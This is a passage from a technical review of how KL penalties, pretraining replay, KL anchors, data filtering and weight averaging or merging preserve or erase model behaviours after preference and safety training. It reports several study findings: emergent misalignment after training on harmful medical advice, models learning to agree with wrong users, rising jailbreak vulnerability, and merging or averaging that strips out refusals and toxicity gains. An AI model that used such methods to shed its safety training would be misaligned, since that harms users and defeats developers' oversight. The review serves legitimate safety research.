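Without a KL penalty, the optimum in the first row would be zero flattery. The retained share is therefore 0.84 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.34 at $\beta = 2$, so the stronger penalty preserves most of the flattery. In the second row, the behavior stays at 20% for every value of $\beta$ because the reward does not favor changing it, so the developer needs a better reward.

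Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters. At InstructGPT's usual $\beta$ of 0.02, a reward difference of 1 would in theory eliminate the behavior, although real training stops well short of the optimum. At that setting, the KL penalty could preserve only behaviors that the reward model barely penalized.

A likely reason the benchmarks failed to recover is that the penalty covers only the model's answers to customers' prompts. It limits change where the reward encourages change, but doesn't directly limit change on passages like those in DROP. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data itself was critical.

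This result is in tension with *RL's Razor*, which recommends that training explicitly minimize KL divergence from the base model to avoid forgetting. The two can both hold if divergence on the new task predicts forgetting across ordinary training runs, but directly reducing it is a poor way to prevent forgetting. However, the InstructGPT sweep used one small model and two benchmarks.

### Did replay bring back unwanted behavior?

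Ouyang and colleagues warned that replay "may make certain undesirable behaviors more likely" on some tasks, if the pretraining data contains those behaviors. The replay term makes this plausible. The average log-probability of the pretraining text can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\log p(z)] = -H(D) - \mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,p),$$

where the entropy $H(D)$ does not depend on the model. Replay is therefore a KL penalty too, but one that pulls the model toward the pretraining text, including any insults and falsehoods in it.

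The paper's automatic evaluations compare PPO with PPO-ptx on several behaviors, though none is a dedicated test of the warning. In TruthfulQA, a model answers 817 short questions, many of which invite a common misconception. In RealToxicityPrompts, it continues a partial sentence and a classifier rates the toxicity of the result. Winogender and CrowS-Pairs present sentences that differ in a detail such as a person's gender, and the score is the entropy of the model's choice. An entropy of 1 means the model finds two versions equally likely, which counts as unbiased. The prompts used for the scores below did not ask for truthful or respectful answers. Each cell lists the scores for the models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, in that order.

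| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative answers (%) | 19.3 / 18.6 / 25.1 | 52.4 / 57.4 / 75.2 | 28.5 / 46.4 / 68.9 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.228 / 0.229 / 0.231 | 0.213 / 0.214 / 0.228 | 0.228 / 0.227 / 0.234 |
| Winogender entropy (higher is better) | 0.750 / 0.721 / 0.735 | 0.698 / 0.587 / 0.618 | 0.760 / 0.719 / 0.737 |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy (higher is better) | 0.448 / 0.430 / 0.410 | 0.355 / 0.361 / 0.326 | 0.448 / 0.434 / 0.413 |

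The truthfulness results give the clearest evidence of shielding. Replay removed most of the smallest model's improvement, with a retained share of 0.28, compared with 0.72 for the middle model and 0.87 for the largest. Human raters also judged the smallest PPO-ptx model to be slightly less truthful than GPT-3.

The exact shares are less reliable. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic scores overstated their PPO models' gains, and the results also depend on the prompt. When the prompt combined example questions with an instruction to answer "I have no comment" if unsure, the largest model's retained share was only 0.21. With the instruction alone, the largest PPO-ptx model scored 49.4%, compared with 38.2% for PPO.

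PPO improved the toxicity scores of the two smaller models by 0.015, and replay erased all of this gain in one and nearly all in the other. PPO hardly improved the largest model's score, so the share of that gain remaining after replay is uninformative. These differences are small, and the results have no standard errors.

Replay also returned the models almost exactly to GPT-3's scores on the two bias tests. Here that counts as an improvement, because PPO had lowered the entropy, which the tests score as more bias. Ouyang and colleagues caution that lower entropy may mean only that a model is more certain of its choices, whether or not they follow a stereotype.

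When the prompt doesn't ask for polite, respectful and unbiased text, every PPO-ptx score on toxicity and both bias tests is within 0.010 of GPT-3's. With that request, PPO-ptx is less toxic than GPT-3 at every size (0.196 against 0.233 for the largest) and differs clearly from it on both bias tests. A plausible reading is that replay preserved GPT-3's behavior on inputs that look like ordinary web text, while preference training changed the behavior on inputs that look like instructions. A developer who tested only instructions would miss the behavior retained from GPT-3.

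The comparison between PPO and PPO-ptx may not isolate the effect of replay, because Ouyang and colleagues searched for good learning rates for each version and kept the models that people rated highest.

### When replay improves the new task

The InstructGPT results suggest a tradeoff between keeping old abilities and learning new behavior. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also improve performance on the new task. They pretrained 150-million-parameter models on web text and then fine-tuned them on four million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction following. In some runs, they mixed web text into the fine-tuning data and shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps the same.

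Kotha and Liang measure data efficiency, which is how many times more target data a run without replay would need to reach the same loss on unseen target text. The best amount of replay improved it by factors ranging from 1.09 (for code) to 1.87. The benefit depended on how unfamiliar the target data was. When they moved three quarters of the target data into pretraining, replay during fine-tuning no longer helped.

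Kotha and Liang also tested models with eight billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuned to navigate websites, reached 32.86% accuracy without replay and gained up to 4.5 points when they mixed in general instruction data. With replay, a base version learning Basque gained up to two points on a test of commonsense reasoning. They tentatively suggest that replay slightly reduces an instability in the first steps of fine-tuning, and that it may limit overfitting to a small dataset. They compare replay to weight averaging, except that it averages over data instead of parameters.

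*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar benefit for reinforcement learning on mathematics. Without replay, the model kept improving on its training problems but got worse at problems it had previously solved. Replay reduced these losses and raised the final share of problems the model solved on the first attempt.

A retained share above 1 is therefore possible in principle. But the models in these experiments were learning skills, such as Basque, that web text rarely undermines. Behavioral training often opposes something common in the replayed text, such as the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Kotha and Liang scored only the target task, so their results don't show whether replay would make a habit easier or harder to remove.

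### KL anchors compared with data mixing

A developer can compute the KL penalty on a separate set of prompts from those used for the reward. These prompts, called anchors, let the developer choose where the model should stay the same. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with replay. Their goal, the reverse of InstructGPT's, was to teach a model something new without spoiling its existing good behavior.

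In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. Such training tends to make a model's answers harmful on other subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They tried to confine the change to medicine with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. A language model graded answers from 0 to 100. They counted scores of at least 80 as aligned because the original model never scored lower.

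Let $L_{\text{task}}$ be the loss on the medical data and $A$ the set of good examples. Mixing with a weight $\lambda$ minimizes

$$L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in A}[\log p(y\mid x)],$$

whereas the KL anchor ignores the recorded answers and compares the two models' predictions:

$$L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in A}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

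Plain mixing failed to protect the model and slightly reduced its alignment outside medicine. Weighting the good examples more heavily protected it, but the model then learned less from the medical data. The KL anchor and DPO best combined the two goals among the seven methods tested. No method avoided the tradeoff, although longer training with the KL anchor reduced it.

The other experiment used a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and problems about greatest common divisors. In the training data, users sometimes asked for confirmation of a proposed answer, which was always right. The model improved at mathematics but also learned to agree with users who were wrong. To prevent this, Azarbal and colleagues used examples in which the assistant corrects a false claim about a capital city. The KL anchor again did well, and gradient projection did best, but with six runs per method the uncertainty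 was large.

Discussing the results, one of the researchers suggested that mixing and the anchor differed because someone other than the model had written the good answers, so mixing taught the model the quirks of that dataset. The researcher added that some of those answers were good only in comparison with a worse alternative. The identity used above for pretraining text supports this explanation. If the starting model writes the answers, the average mixing loss equals a constant plus $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p)$, so mixing differs from the usual KL penalty only in direction. *GR-SAP* (2026) replays a model's own safety answers while teaching it a new skill, so the source of the replayed data may matter as much as its subject.

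The choice of prompts matters too. In the Gemma experiment, only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented false agreement on that topic. Azarbal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a toy task, where a model learned to name a color from a point's position and a trigger word. They then reversed the colors for words about positive emotions, and accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Replaying one word from another category mostly restored accuracy only on that word, but replaying five often restored it in other categories as well. Words for negative emotions were the hardest to protect, presumably because they most resemble the words whose colors were reversed.

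Because of this locality, anchors on algebra are unlikely to preserve a bad habit that a developer wants to remove, such as flattery, but they may also fail to protect abilities unlike algebra. Anchors on conversations in which the model flatters people would preserve the flattery directly. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) avoids this by computing the KL penalty on general instructions, usually 1,000, that show neither the wanted nor the unwanted trait.

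*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives, including SFT, DPO and SFT with a KL penalty, on harmless data such as mathematics and legal questions. The researchers tested whether the models still resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal, and whether they gave narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic answers to personality questions. Long training with SFT made such answers more common. The researchers found no significant change with the KL penalty or with ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT, even after 800,000 tokens.

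The evidence that the KL penalty substantially limits the rise in jailbreak vulnerability is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Averaged over all training lengths on GSM8K, jailbreaks succeeded 11.5% of the time against the KL-trained Llama model, the highest rate of the six, compared with 8.5% for SFT and 6.8% for ORPO. On the other three datasets, the KL penalty and SFT differed by less than a percentage point, well within the uncertainty.

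The personality result matches the second row of the flattery example. Training on mathematics does not push a model toward narcissism, so a KL penalty keeps that trait where it was. Vennemeyer and colleagues started from models with acceptable personalities. The same penalty would presumably also preserve an unacceptable personality, unless the training data pushed against it.

### Filtering the replayed data

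Replaying pretraining data may bring back unwanted behaviors that the model first learned from it. As possible remedies, Ouyang and colleagues proposed filtering toxic content out of the pretraining mix or adding synthetic instructions to it, but they did not test either idea.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested an early form of such filtering during pretraining. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each document for toxicity, personal information or, for Python code, style guide violations. For filtering, they discarded the worst-rated documents and repeated the others to keep the amount of training the same.

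Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted output on all three tasks. But on personal information and code style, it also reduced general capability more than any other method, as measured by how far the model's predictions diverged from those of a much stronger model. Benchmark results were more mixed. On HumanEval, filtering was the only method that matched ordinary pretraining when the model had 100 attempts at each problem.

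Korbak and colleagues got better results overall by keeping the bad text and labeling it. In conditional training, a marker before each sentence or line of code shows whether its rating was good or bad, and users later prompt the model with the good marker. This reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 while largely preserving capabilities. A developer could label replayed text in the same way, so that the model still trains on it without treating it as an example to follow.

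Filtering a replay set should reduce capabilities less than filtering a whole pretraining corpus, because the model has already learned from the full corpus and replay only has to preserve what it learned. Korbak and colleagues did something similar when they continued training ordinary pretrained models on filtered text, but they did this to remove unwanted behavior and did not test the filtered text as replay alongside other training. Filtering also requires a classifier that recognizes the unwanted behavior. Toxicity classifiers exist, but flattery and confident errors are harder to detect in web text, and a filter for insults would not remove misconceptions.

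Replay may not need meaningful text. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used random token sequences as anchors while training models that process images and text. These worked as well as a curated set of real examples covering five kinds of ability, and better when the number of anchors was modest. With random anchors, the largest drop on any benchmark was between 0.1% and 9.1%, depending on the model and the training data, while every competing method lost at least 36% on some benchmark. Random tokens contain no insults or myths for a model to relearn, so there is nothing to filter. But these results only measure capabilities. An anchor that preserves abilities without containing any text about them could preserve bad habits in the same way, and filtering would not prevent that.

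## Averaging the weights from before and after preference training

Weight averaging uses no replayed text, so there is nothing to filter, and it requires no further training. With $\theta_0$ for the parameters before preference training and $\theta_1$ for those after it, the averaged model is

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

If training raised a parameter from 0.40 to 0.50, then $\alpha = 0.8$ gives 0.48. The calculation takes little compute, so a developer can produce many versions, run the capability regression suite on each, and release the best one.

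The formula also equals $\theta_1 - (1-\alpha)(\theta_1-\theta_0)$. Averaging therefore subtracts part of the preference-training task vector, whereas other methods subtract the task vector of one unwanted behavior.

### Why an average of two models works

Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces a useless network. Song and Zheng explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) that the order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so the average combines units with unrelated roles. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because both versions start from the same parameters and each unit mostly keeps its role. The loss usually stays low along the straight line between the two versions' weights, a property called linear mode connectivity.

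Song and Zheng give a bound on the loss at the midpoint. The same argument works for any $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta(\alpha)) \le (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \frac{M}{2}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

Here $M$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The last term is small if training moved the parameters only a short distance, and the averaged model's loss is then at most slightly above the weighted average of the two models' losses.

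If every score changed linearly between the two models, averaging would keep a share $\alpha$ of the behavioral improvement and recover a share $1-\alpha$ of the lost capability. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the developer would keep 80% of the improvement and recover 20% of the loss. Averaging is attractive only if capabilities return faster than in this linear baseline or the new behavior fades more slowly.

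### Lin and colleagues' comparison of methods

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared averaging with a wide range of other protections. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits them with the first comprehensive study of the alignment tax.

Their main model was OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with public pretraining data. They first taught it to follow instructions, which gave $\theta_0$, and then trained it on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each, and the model trained on those. They measured capability with four tests of commonsense and general question answering (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, RACE and PIQA), two of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), and French-to-English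 translation.

As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Commonsense scores improved at first and then fell too. Lin and colleagues tried to limit the damage by stopping early, penalizing changes to the parameters, training with LoRA, penalizing changes to the model's predictions, and averaging parameters during training. All of these reduced the alignment tax but gave up some reward. Averaging the finished model with $\theta_0$ offered a better tradeoff than nearly every alternative. The paper plots reward against each group of benchmarks, which shows which method did better but not how much reward was lost for each skill recovered.

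Averaging also beat a KL penalty when Lin and colleagues trained with PPO. They tested penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Below 0.05, training collapsed before the model reached its highest reward, so they could not test a value like InstructGPT's 0.02.

The comparison with replay is more mixed. Lin and colleagues added between a quarter and four times as much pretraining text as preference data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on commonsense and translation. They suggest that the replayed text covered too little of what the model had learned. Even the largest amount, about 1.6 billion tokens, was only 0.13% of the 1.2-trillion-token pretraining corpus. Averaging doesn't have this coverage problem, because $\theta_0$ contains everything the model had learned before preference training.

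### Different ratios for different layers

Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA-3B's 26 layers into an input part (layers 1–8), a middle part (9–17) and an output part (18–26). They averaged one part at a time and left the other two as they were after preference training. Averaging only the input part improved both the reward and the benchmark scores.

They explain this with a simplified model of two classifiers. Each classifier relies on $n$ features, of which $n_o$ are common to both, and each feature fails with probability $p$. If the two tasks are similar, averaging raises accuracy from

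$$F_p\big((1-p)\sqrt{n}\big) \quad\text{to}\quad F_p\!\left((1-p)\,\frac{\sqrt{2}\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right),$$

where $F_p$ is an increasing function. With 20 features each and 5 in common, the factor multiplying $1-p$ rises from 4.47 to 5.66. With all 20 in common it stays at 4.47, because the second classifier contributes nothing new. If the tasks are unrelated, averaging neither helps nor hurts. Lin and colleagues argue that early layers do similar work for every task, such as representing words, so both preference training and reading comprehension benefit from averaging them.

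The theory doesn't cover the case that matters most for shielding, in which training removes a bad habit. $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ then favor different answers to the same prompt, so the tasks are neither similar nor unrelated, and the theory doesn't predict which answer the averaged model will give.

Lin and colleagues built on this finding with heterogeneous model averaging, which gives each part of the model its own ratio. The method fixes the mean of the ratios and searches for the combination that best preserves the reward. To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, it collects about 2,000 high-reward answers from the trained model and chooses the ratios that make those answers most probable. This improved the tradeoff for all three training algorithms they tried. Dividing the model into six or nine parts instead of three raised the reward slightly but lowered reading comprehension,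 probably because the search overfitted to the reward.

The search uses no capability benchmarks, which is an advantage. When Lin and colleagues used an existing method to tune the ratios on reading comprehension, the resulting model did poorly on commonsense tasks. A developer who tunes the average on one part of a regression suite may preserve only the capabilities that part tests.

They also tested two seven-billion-parameter models that others had trained with DPO. For Zephyr-7B-β, which is based on Mistral-7B, averaging raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness judged by GPT-4, from 8.10% to 9.32%. Reading comprehension rose from 37.47 to 38.93 and translation from 36.55 to 37.23. For Zephyr-7B-Gemma, the win rate rose by only 0.2 points and reading comprehension by 1.3. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, so the changes in win rate could be noise, but neither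 model shows a loss.

Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which they report reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. If $\alpha$ is the weight on the preference-trained model, this keeps only a fifth of the change from preference training, and it is hard to see why that would not lower reward. The advice would make more sense if $\alpha$ were the weight on the old model. A developer should test the whole range of $\alpha$ before adopting 0.2.

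### What a reward score leaves out

All these experiments measure alignment with a reward model's score or a judge's preference between answers. Both measures combine many behaviors, so the results cannot show which unwanted behaviors returned when the reward fell.

Suppose harmful requests make up 5% of the test prompts, and training raised the reward by the same amount on every prompt. If averaging undid all of the improvement on harmful requests and none of it elsewhere, the retained share for the reward would still be 0.95. A developer would probably accept that tradeoff without knowing that the model had gone back to helping with crimes.

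### Restoring calibration

In the examples so far, the old model had the worse behavior. But post-training introduces overconfidence, and averaging can remove it.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $N$ answers into groups $B_1,\dots,B_K$ by confidence and averages the gap in each group:

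$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_k)-\text{confidence}(B_k)\big|.$$

A model that is always 90% confident but right only 40% of the time has an ECE of 0.5.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared pretrained Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with their developers' instruction-following versions. Every instruction-following version was worse calibrated on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% without a comparable gain in accuracy.

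Hu and colleagues then averaged each pair. Their $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model, so the average undoes part of supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. Most of their results use spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of parameters, but straight-line averaging gave nearly the same MMLU-Pro scores. The table lists some of the averages that scored best on MMLU-Pro. The last column gives the retained share for instruction following on IFEval, calculated from their scores.

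| Model | $\alpha$ | Accuracy: pretrained / released / average | ECE: pretrained / released / average | Retained share, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.5 | 42.4 / 39.8 / 44.1 | 0.024 / 0.533 / 0.265 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 49.4 / 47.8 / 51.9 | 0.037 / 0.478 / 0.219 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.7 | 43.6 / 43.1 / 45.8 | 0.063 / 0.451 / 0.192 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 32.7 / 37.7 / 37.7 | 0.059 / 0.191 / 0.064 | 0.48 |

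Averaging removed between half and nearly all of the added calibration error. The averaged Gemma and Qwen models were also about two points more accurate than either of the models they came from. MMLU-Pro has roughly 12,000 questions, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gain, although choosing the best of several coefficients on the same test inflates it a little. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training leaves the parameters in a narrow region of low loss, where models tend to be overconfident, and that averaging moves the parameters toward a flatter region. They acknowledge having no formal theory of why the average outperforms both models.

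Averaging also helped on tasks without a single right answer. On a test of how well a model predicts the spread of opinions in a human population, the best averaged model scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the pretrained model and 18.2 for the released one.

These averages lost between 37% and 52% of the instruction-following gains from post-training, as the IFEval column shows. The safest coefficient also depends on the model. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the share of those gains retained is 0.98 for Gemma 3 12B, 0.65 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B. The default of 0.5 that Hu and colleagues propose for accuracy would be a poor choice for an assistant. Going beyond the trained model doesn't help either. When they set $\alpha$ to 2 for Gemma 3 12B, its IFEval score dropped from 77.1 to 10.3.

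### The safety gains that averaging removed

Hu and colleagues also ran two safety tests on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. ToxiGen concerns hateful statements about social groups, and higher scores are safer. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, and lower scores are safer. The table shows how the Gemma model's scores change with $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen (higher is safer) | WMDP (lower is safer) |
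|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 (released) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

At $\alpha = 0.9$, averaging recovers 64% of the lost MMLU-Pro accuracy and keeps 98% of the gain on IFEval, but it keeps only 35% of the gain on ToxiGen. At $\alpha = 0.5$, almost none of the ToxiGen gain remains. A release gate that tests only MMLU-Pro and IFEval would pass the $\alpha = 0.9$ model without detecting the ToxiGen loss.

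Qwen 2.5 7B lost even more. Post-training had raised its ToxiGen score from 60.3 to 82.8, but at $\alpha = 0.9$ it fell to 58.1, slightly below the pretrained model's score.

These results are strong evidence that averaging can undo a trained safety behavior, but the exact shares are less certain. The Gemma score stays at 43.2 or 43.3 for every coefficient from 0 to 0.5, as it would if the model gave the same answer to nearly every item, so the test may not detect changes in the model in that range. The 28-point jump between 0.9 and 1 may also reflect a threshold in how the model responds to the test's format.

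Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk because anyone can already download the pretrained model, which they call the safety floor. This is reasonable for deliberate misuse, but users of a product would get the averaged model in place of the safer one. Their results also don't quite support calling the pretrained model a floor. All nine Qwen averages scored below it on ToxiGen, by one to three points. On WMDP, every Gemma average, and every Qwen average from $\alpha = 0.4$ upward, showed slightly more hazardous knowledge than either of the models it came from. Averaging seems to have improved dangerous knowledge along with other capabilities.

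If calibration is the only goal, a developer can use temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidence scores with a single constant. Hu and colleagues point out that it needs labeled examples for each task and cannot raise accuracy. But it doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't bring back an old behavior.

### When the old model has nothing to restore

Averaging can restore calibration only if the old model was well calibrated. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of averaging on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models trained on their own correct solutions to mathematics problems. They measured confidence by asking each model whether its answer was correct.

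Merging barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE) of the Llama models. For the eight-billion-parameter version, ECE went from 0.494 to 0.492. The model from before preference training had an ECE of 0.496, so there was no better calibration to recover. Among the Qwen models, merging improved ECE from 0.273 to 0.240 in one case and worsened it from 0.179 to 0.190 in another.

Yeom and colleagues also developed a training method that teaches a model to judge its own solutions. It reduced the ECE of a three-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.376 to 0.108. Merging the resulting model with an earlier version raised ECE to 0.167, which preserved 78% of the reduction. Merging had improved the calibration of Hu's Gemma models, but it worsened calibration here because the newer model was better calibrated than the earlier one.

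### Merging at every training step

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, merged during training instead of once at the end. Let $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ be the pretrained model and $\tau = \theta_0 - \theta_{\text{pre}}$ the task vector of supervised fine-tuning. If $\Delta_t$ is the ordinary update at step $t$, their method called OnDARE makes the update

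$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} + (1-w)\,F(\Delta_t) + w\,F(\tau).$$

The function $F$ sets randomly chosen entries to zero, and $w$ is a very small weight. Each step therefore moves the model toward higher reward and slightly further in the direction of supervised fine-tuning.

This differs from averaging in two ways. First, the added term moves the model slightly further toward whatever the demonstrations taught, which could include bad behavior, rather than back toward $\theta_0$. Second, training continues after each merge, so later updates can correct a merge that lowered the reward, which isn't possible with a single merge at the end.

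Lu and colleagues trained three models with DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs. Each cell shows the average score on the capability benchmarks, then the scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, two tests in which GPT-4 judges the answers.

| Model | Before DPO | DPO | DPO, then averaging | DPO with OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 41.8 / 4.37 / 3.99 | 41.8 / 4.59 / 4.79 | 42.0 / 4.56 / 3.83 | 42.3 / 4.83 / 4.84 |
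| Qwen 1.5 7B | 57.3 / 6.97 / 10.71 | 58.4 / 7.18 / 11.66 | 58.2 / 6.90 / 10.01 | 59.5 / 7.30 / 11.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.7 / 7.97 / 22.92 | 58.0 / 8.04 / 24.10 | 56.8 / 8.15 / 24.12 | 59.3 / 8.23 / 25.67 |

OnDARE scored highest on every measure for all three models. Averaging at the end did much worse here than in Lin's experiments. Both averaged Qwen models scored below the pre-DPO model on AlpacaEval, so averaging erased all of DPO's improvement on that test. However, DPO had not lowered the average capability score of any of the three models, so there was little alignment tax to recover, although individual categories such as coding had declined in some cases.

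Lu and colleagues connected the two approaches by varying how often they merged. Merging every $K$ steps is online merging when $K = 1$ and ordinary merging when $K$ is the full length of the run. As $K$ rose from 5 to 200 on the smallest model, MT-Bench scores fell sharply, while the capability average declined less. Frequent merging therefore matters more for keeping the benefits of preference training than for preventing forgetting, which fits the idea that later updates repair the damage.

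Online merging also partly replaced the KL penalty. When the penalty for Qwen 1.5 7B was reduced to 0.001, ordinary training lowered the model's MT-Bench score to 6.25, while a related online method kept it above 6.9.

The capability benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, instruction following, reading, knowledge, tool use and unwanted switching between languages, but not safety or honesty. Later updates would presumably correct an old behavior that the preference data penalizes, but a behavior that the data doesn't cover could return and stay.

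### Long-context recovery in SmolLM3

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a released model whose performance comes partly from averaging weights. The model has three billion parameters and can process up to 128,000 tokens at once. After supervised fine-tuning and preference training with a variant of DPO, it was better at mathematics, science, coding and chat but worse on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts.

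Hugging Face traced the loss mainly to an earlier stage that trained the model to reason step by step, rather than to preference training. The preference data probably also contributed, since its examples contained at most 24,000 tokens.

To repair the loss, Hugging Face first averaged several checkpoints from preference training. It then combined that average (weight 0.9) with a checkpoint from before supervised fine-tuning that still handled long texts well (weight 0.1). The final model matched the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

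The published results for the final SmolLM3 model cover mathematics, coding, knowledge, instruction following and other abilities, but they include no tests of refusals, flattery or honesty before and after the merge. The older checkpoint, which had received neither demonstrations nor preference training as an assistant, made up 10% of the merged weights. Gemma 3 12B lost most of its ToxiGen gain with the same share of old weights. SmolLM3 didn't necessarily suffer a similar loss, but a developer who copies the recipe should test these behaviors again after merging.

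### Misalignment that spreads through merging

Developers also merge models that different people have fine-tuned for different purposes. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues ("One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch") as showing that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. Averaging a model with its version from before preference training carries a similar risk if the training was meant to remove a fault, because the earlier version is then the misaligned model.

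Later methods try to merge more selectively. Choudhary and colleagues describe one that combines only certain directions in parameter space to try to recover lost safety properties, and another, LED-Merging, that identifies the neurons where the models' updates conflict and keeps those updates apart.

Choudhary and colleagues show that a merged model can lose safety behavior even when neither original model is misaligned. They trained two copies of Gemma 3 1B. One learned to rate how harmful a medical request is on a four-level scale, and rated 77.0% of requests correctly. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks, and refused 88.0% of them. Averaging their weights equally produced a model that still refused 81.1% of jailbreaks but rated only 12.7% of requests correctly, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Three more elaborate merging methods gave similar results, with at most 12.9% of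 requests rated correctly.

The task vectors for the two skills were almost perpendicular, so the skills did not pull the parameters in opposite directions. But the refusal task vector was four to five times as long as the other in every layer, partly because the refusal model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the other model on 9,000. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the larger change overwhelmed the smaller one.

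They tested this by retraining the refusal model on only 9,000 examples. This shrank its task vector, but the equal average still rated only 10.5% of requests correctly, and the merged model's refusal rate fell to 58.8%. With one of the other merging methods, correct ratings rose to 20.0% while refusals fell to 29.2%. The difference in size between the task vectors therefore explains at most part of the result, and the smaller dataset also produced a refusal model that was weaker even before merging. Choudhary and colleagues propose rescaling the two original task vectors to the same length before merging, which would separate the size of the change from the strength of the behavior.

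## Safety training of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 under four capability protections

The studies so far mostly used different models and data, so their protections are hard to compare. Sun and colleagues tested four protections on the same safety training: weight averaging, LoRA, mixing in general data, and their own method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA). They also published scores for the training without protection, which are needed to calculate a retained share.

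### Data, models and training stages

The experiments start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both already trained to follow instructions. The safety data is 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of prompts and answers rated for safety. GPT-4o mini wrote a refusal for each prompt. SFT trained the models to produce these refusals, and DPO trained them to prefer each refusal to the most unsafe answer in the original data. Sun and colleagues tested SFT alone, DPO alone, and SFT followed by DPO.

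For replay, they added 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of scored answers to general prompts. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt was preferred and the lowest-scoring was rejected. OGPSA used only 400 general examples, 200 from UltraFeedback and 200 from HaluEval, which pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones. It uses these examples to find which parameter changes would damage general abilities, and does not train on them.

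Four of the ten benchmarks measure safety, and on each a higher score means safer behavior. For StrongReject, two jailbreak methods rewrite harmful requests and GPT-4o mini grades the answers. The other three count refusals of plainly harmful requests (XSTest), toxic messages from real users (WildChat), and questions that invite stereotypes (Stereotype). The remaining six benchmarks cover general abilities and include SimpleQA, MMLU and IFEval.

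### How projection preserves a skill

Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss on a set of general data and $g_i$ its gradient. For a small change $\Delta$ in the parameters,

$$L_i(\theta+\Delta) \approx L_i(\theta) + g_i\cdot\Delta.$$

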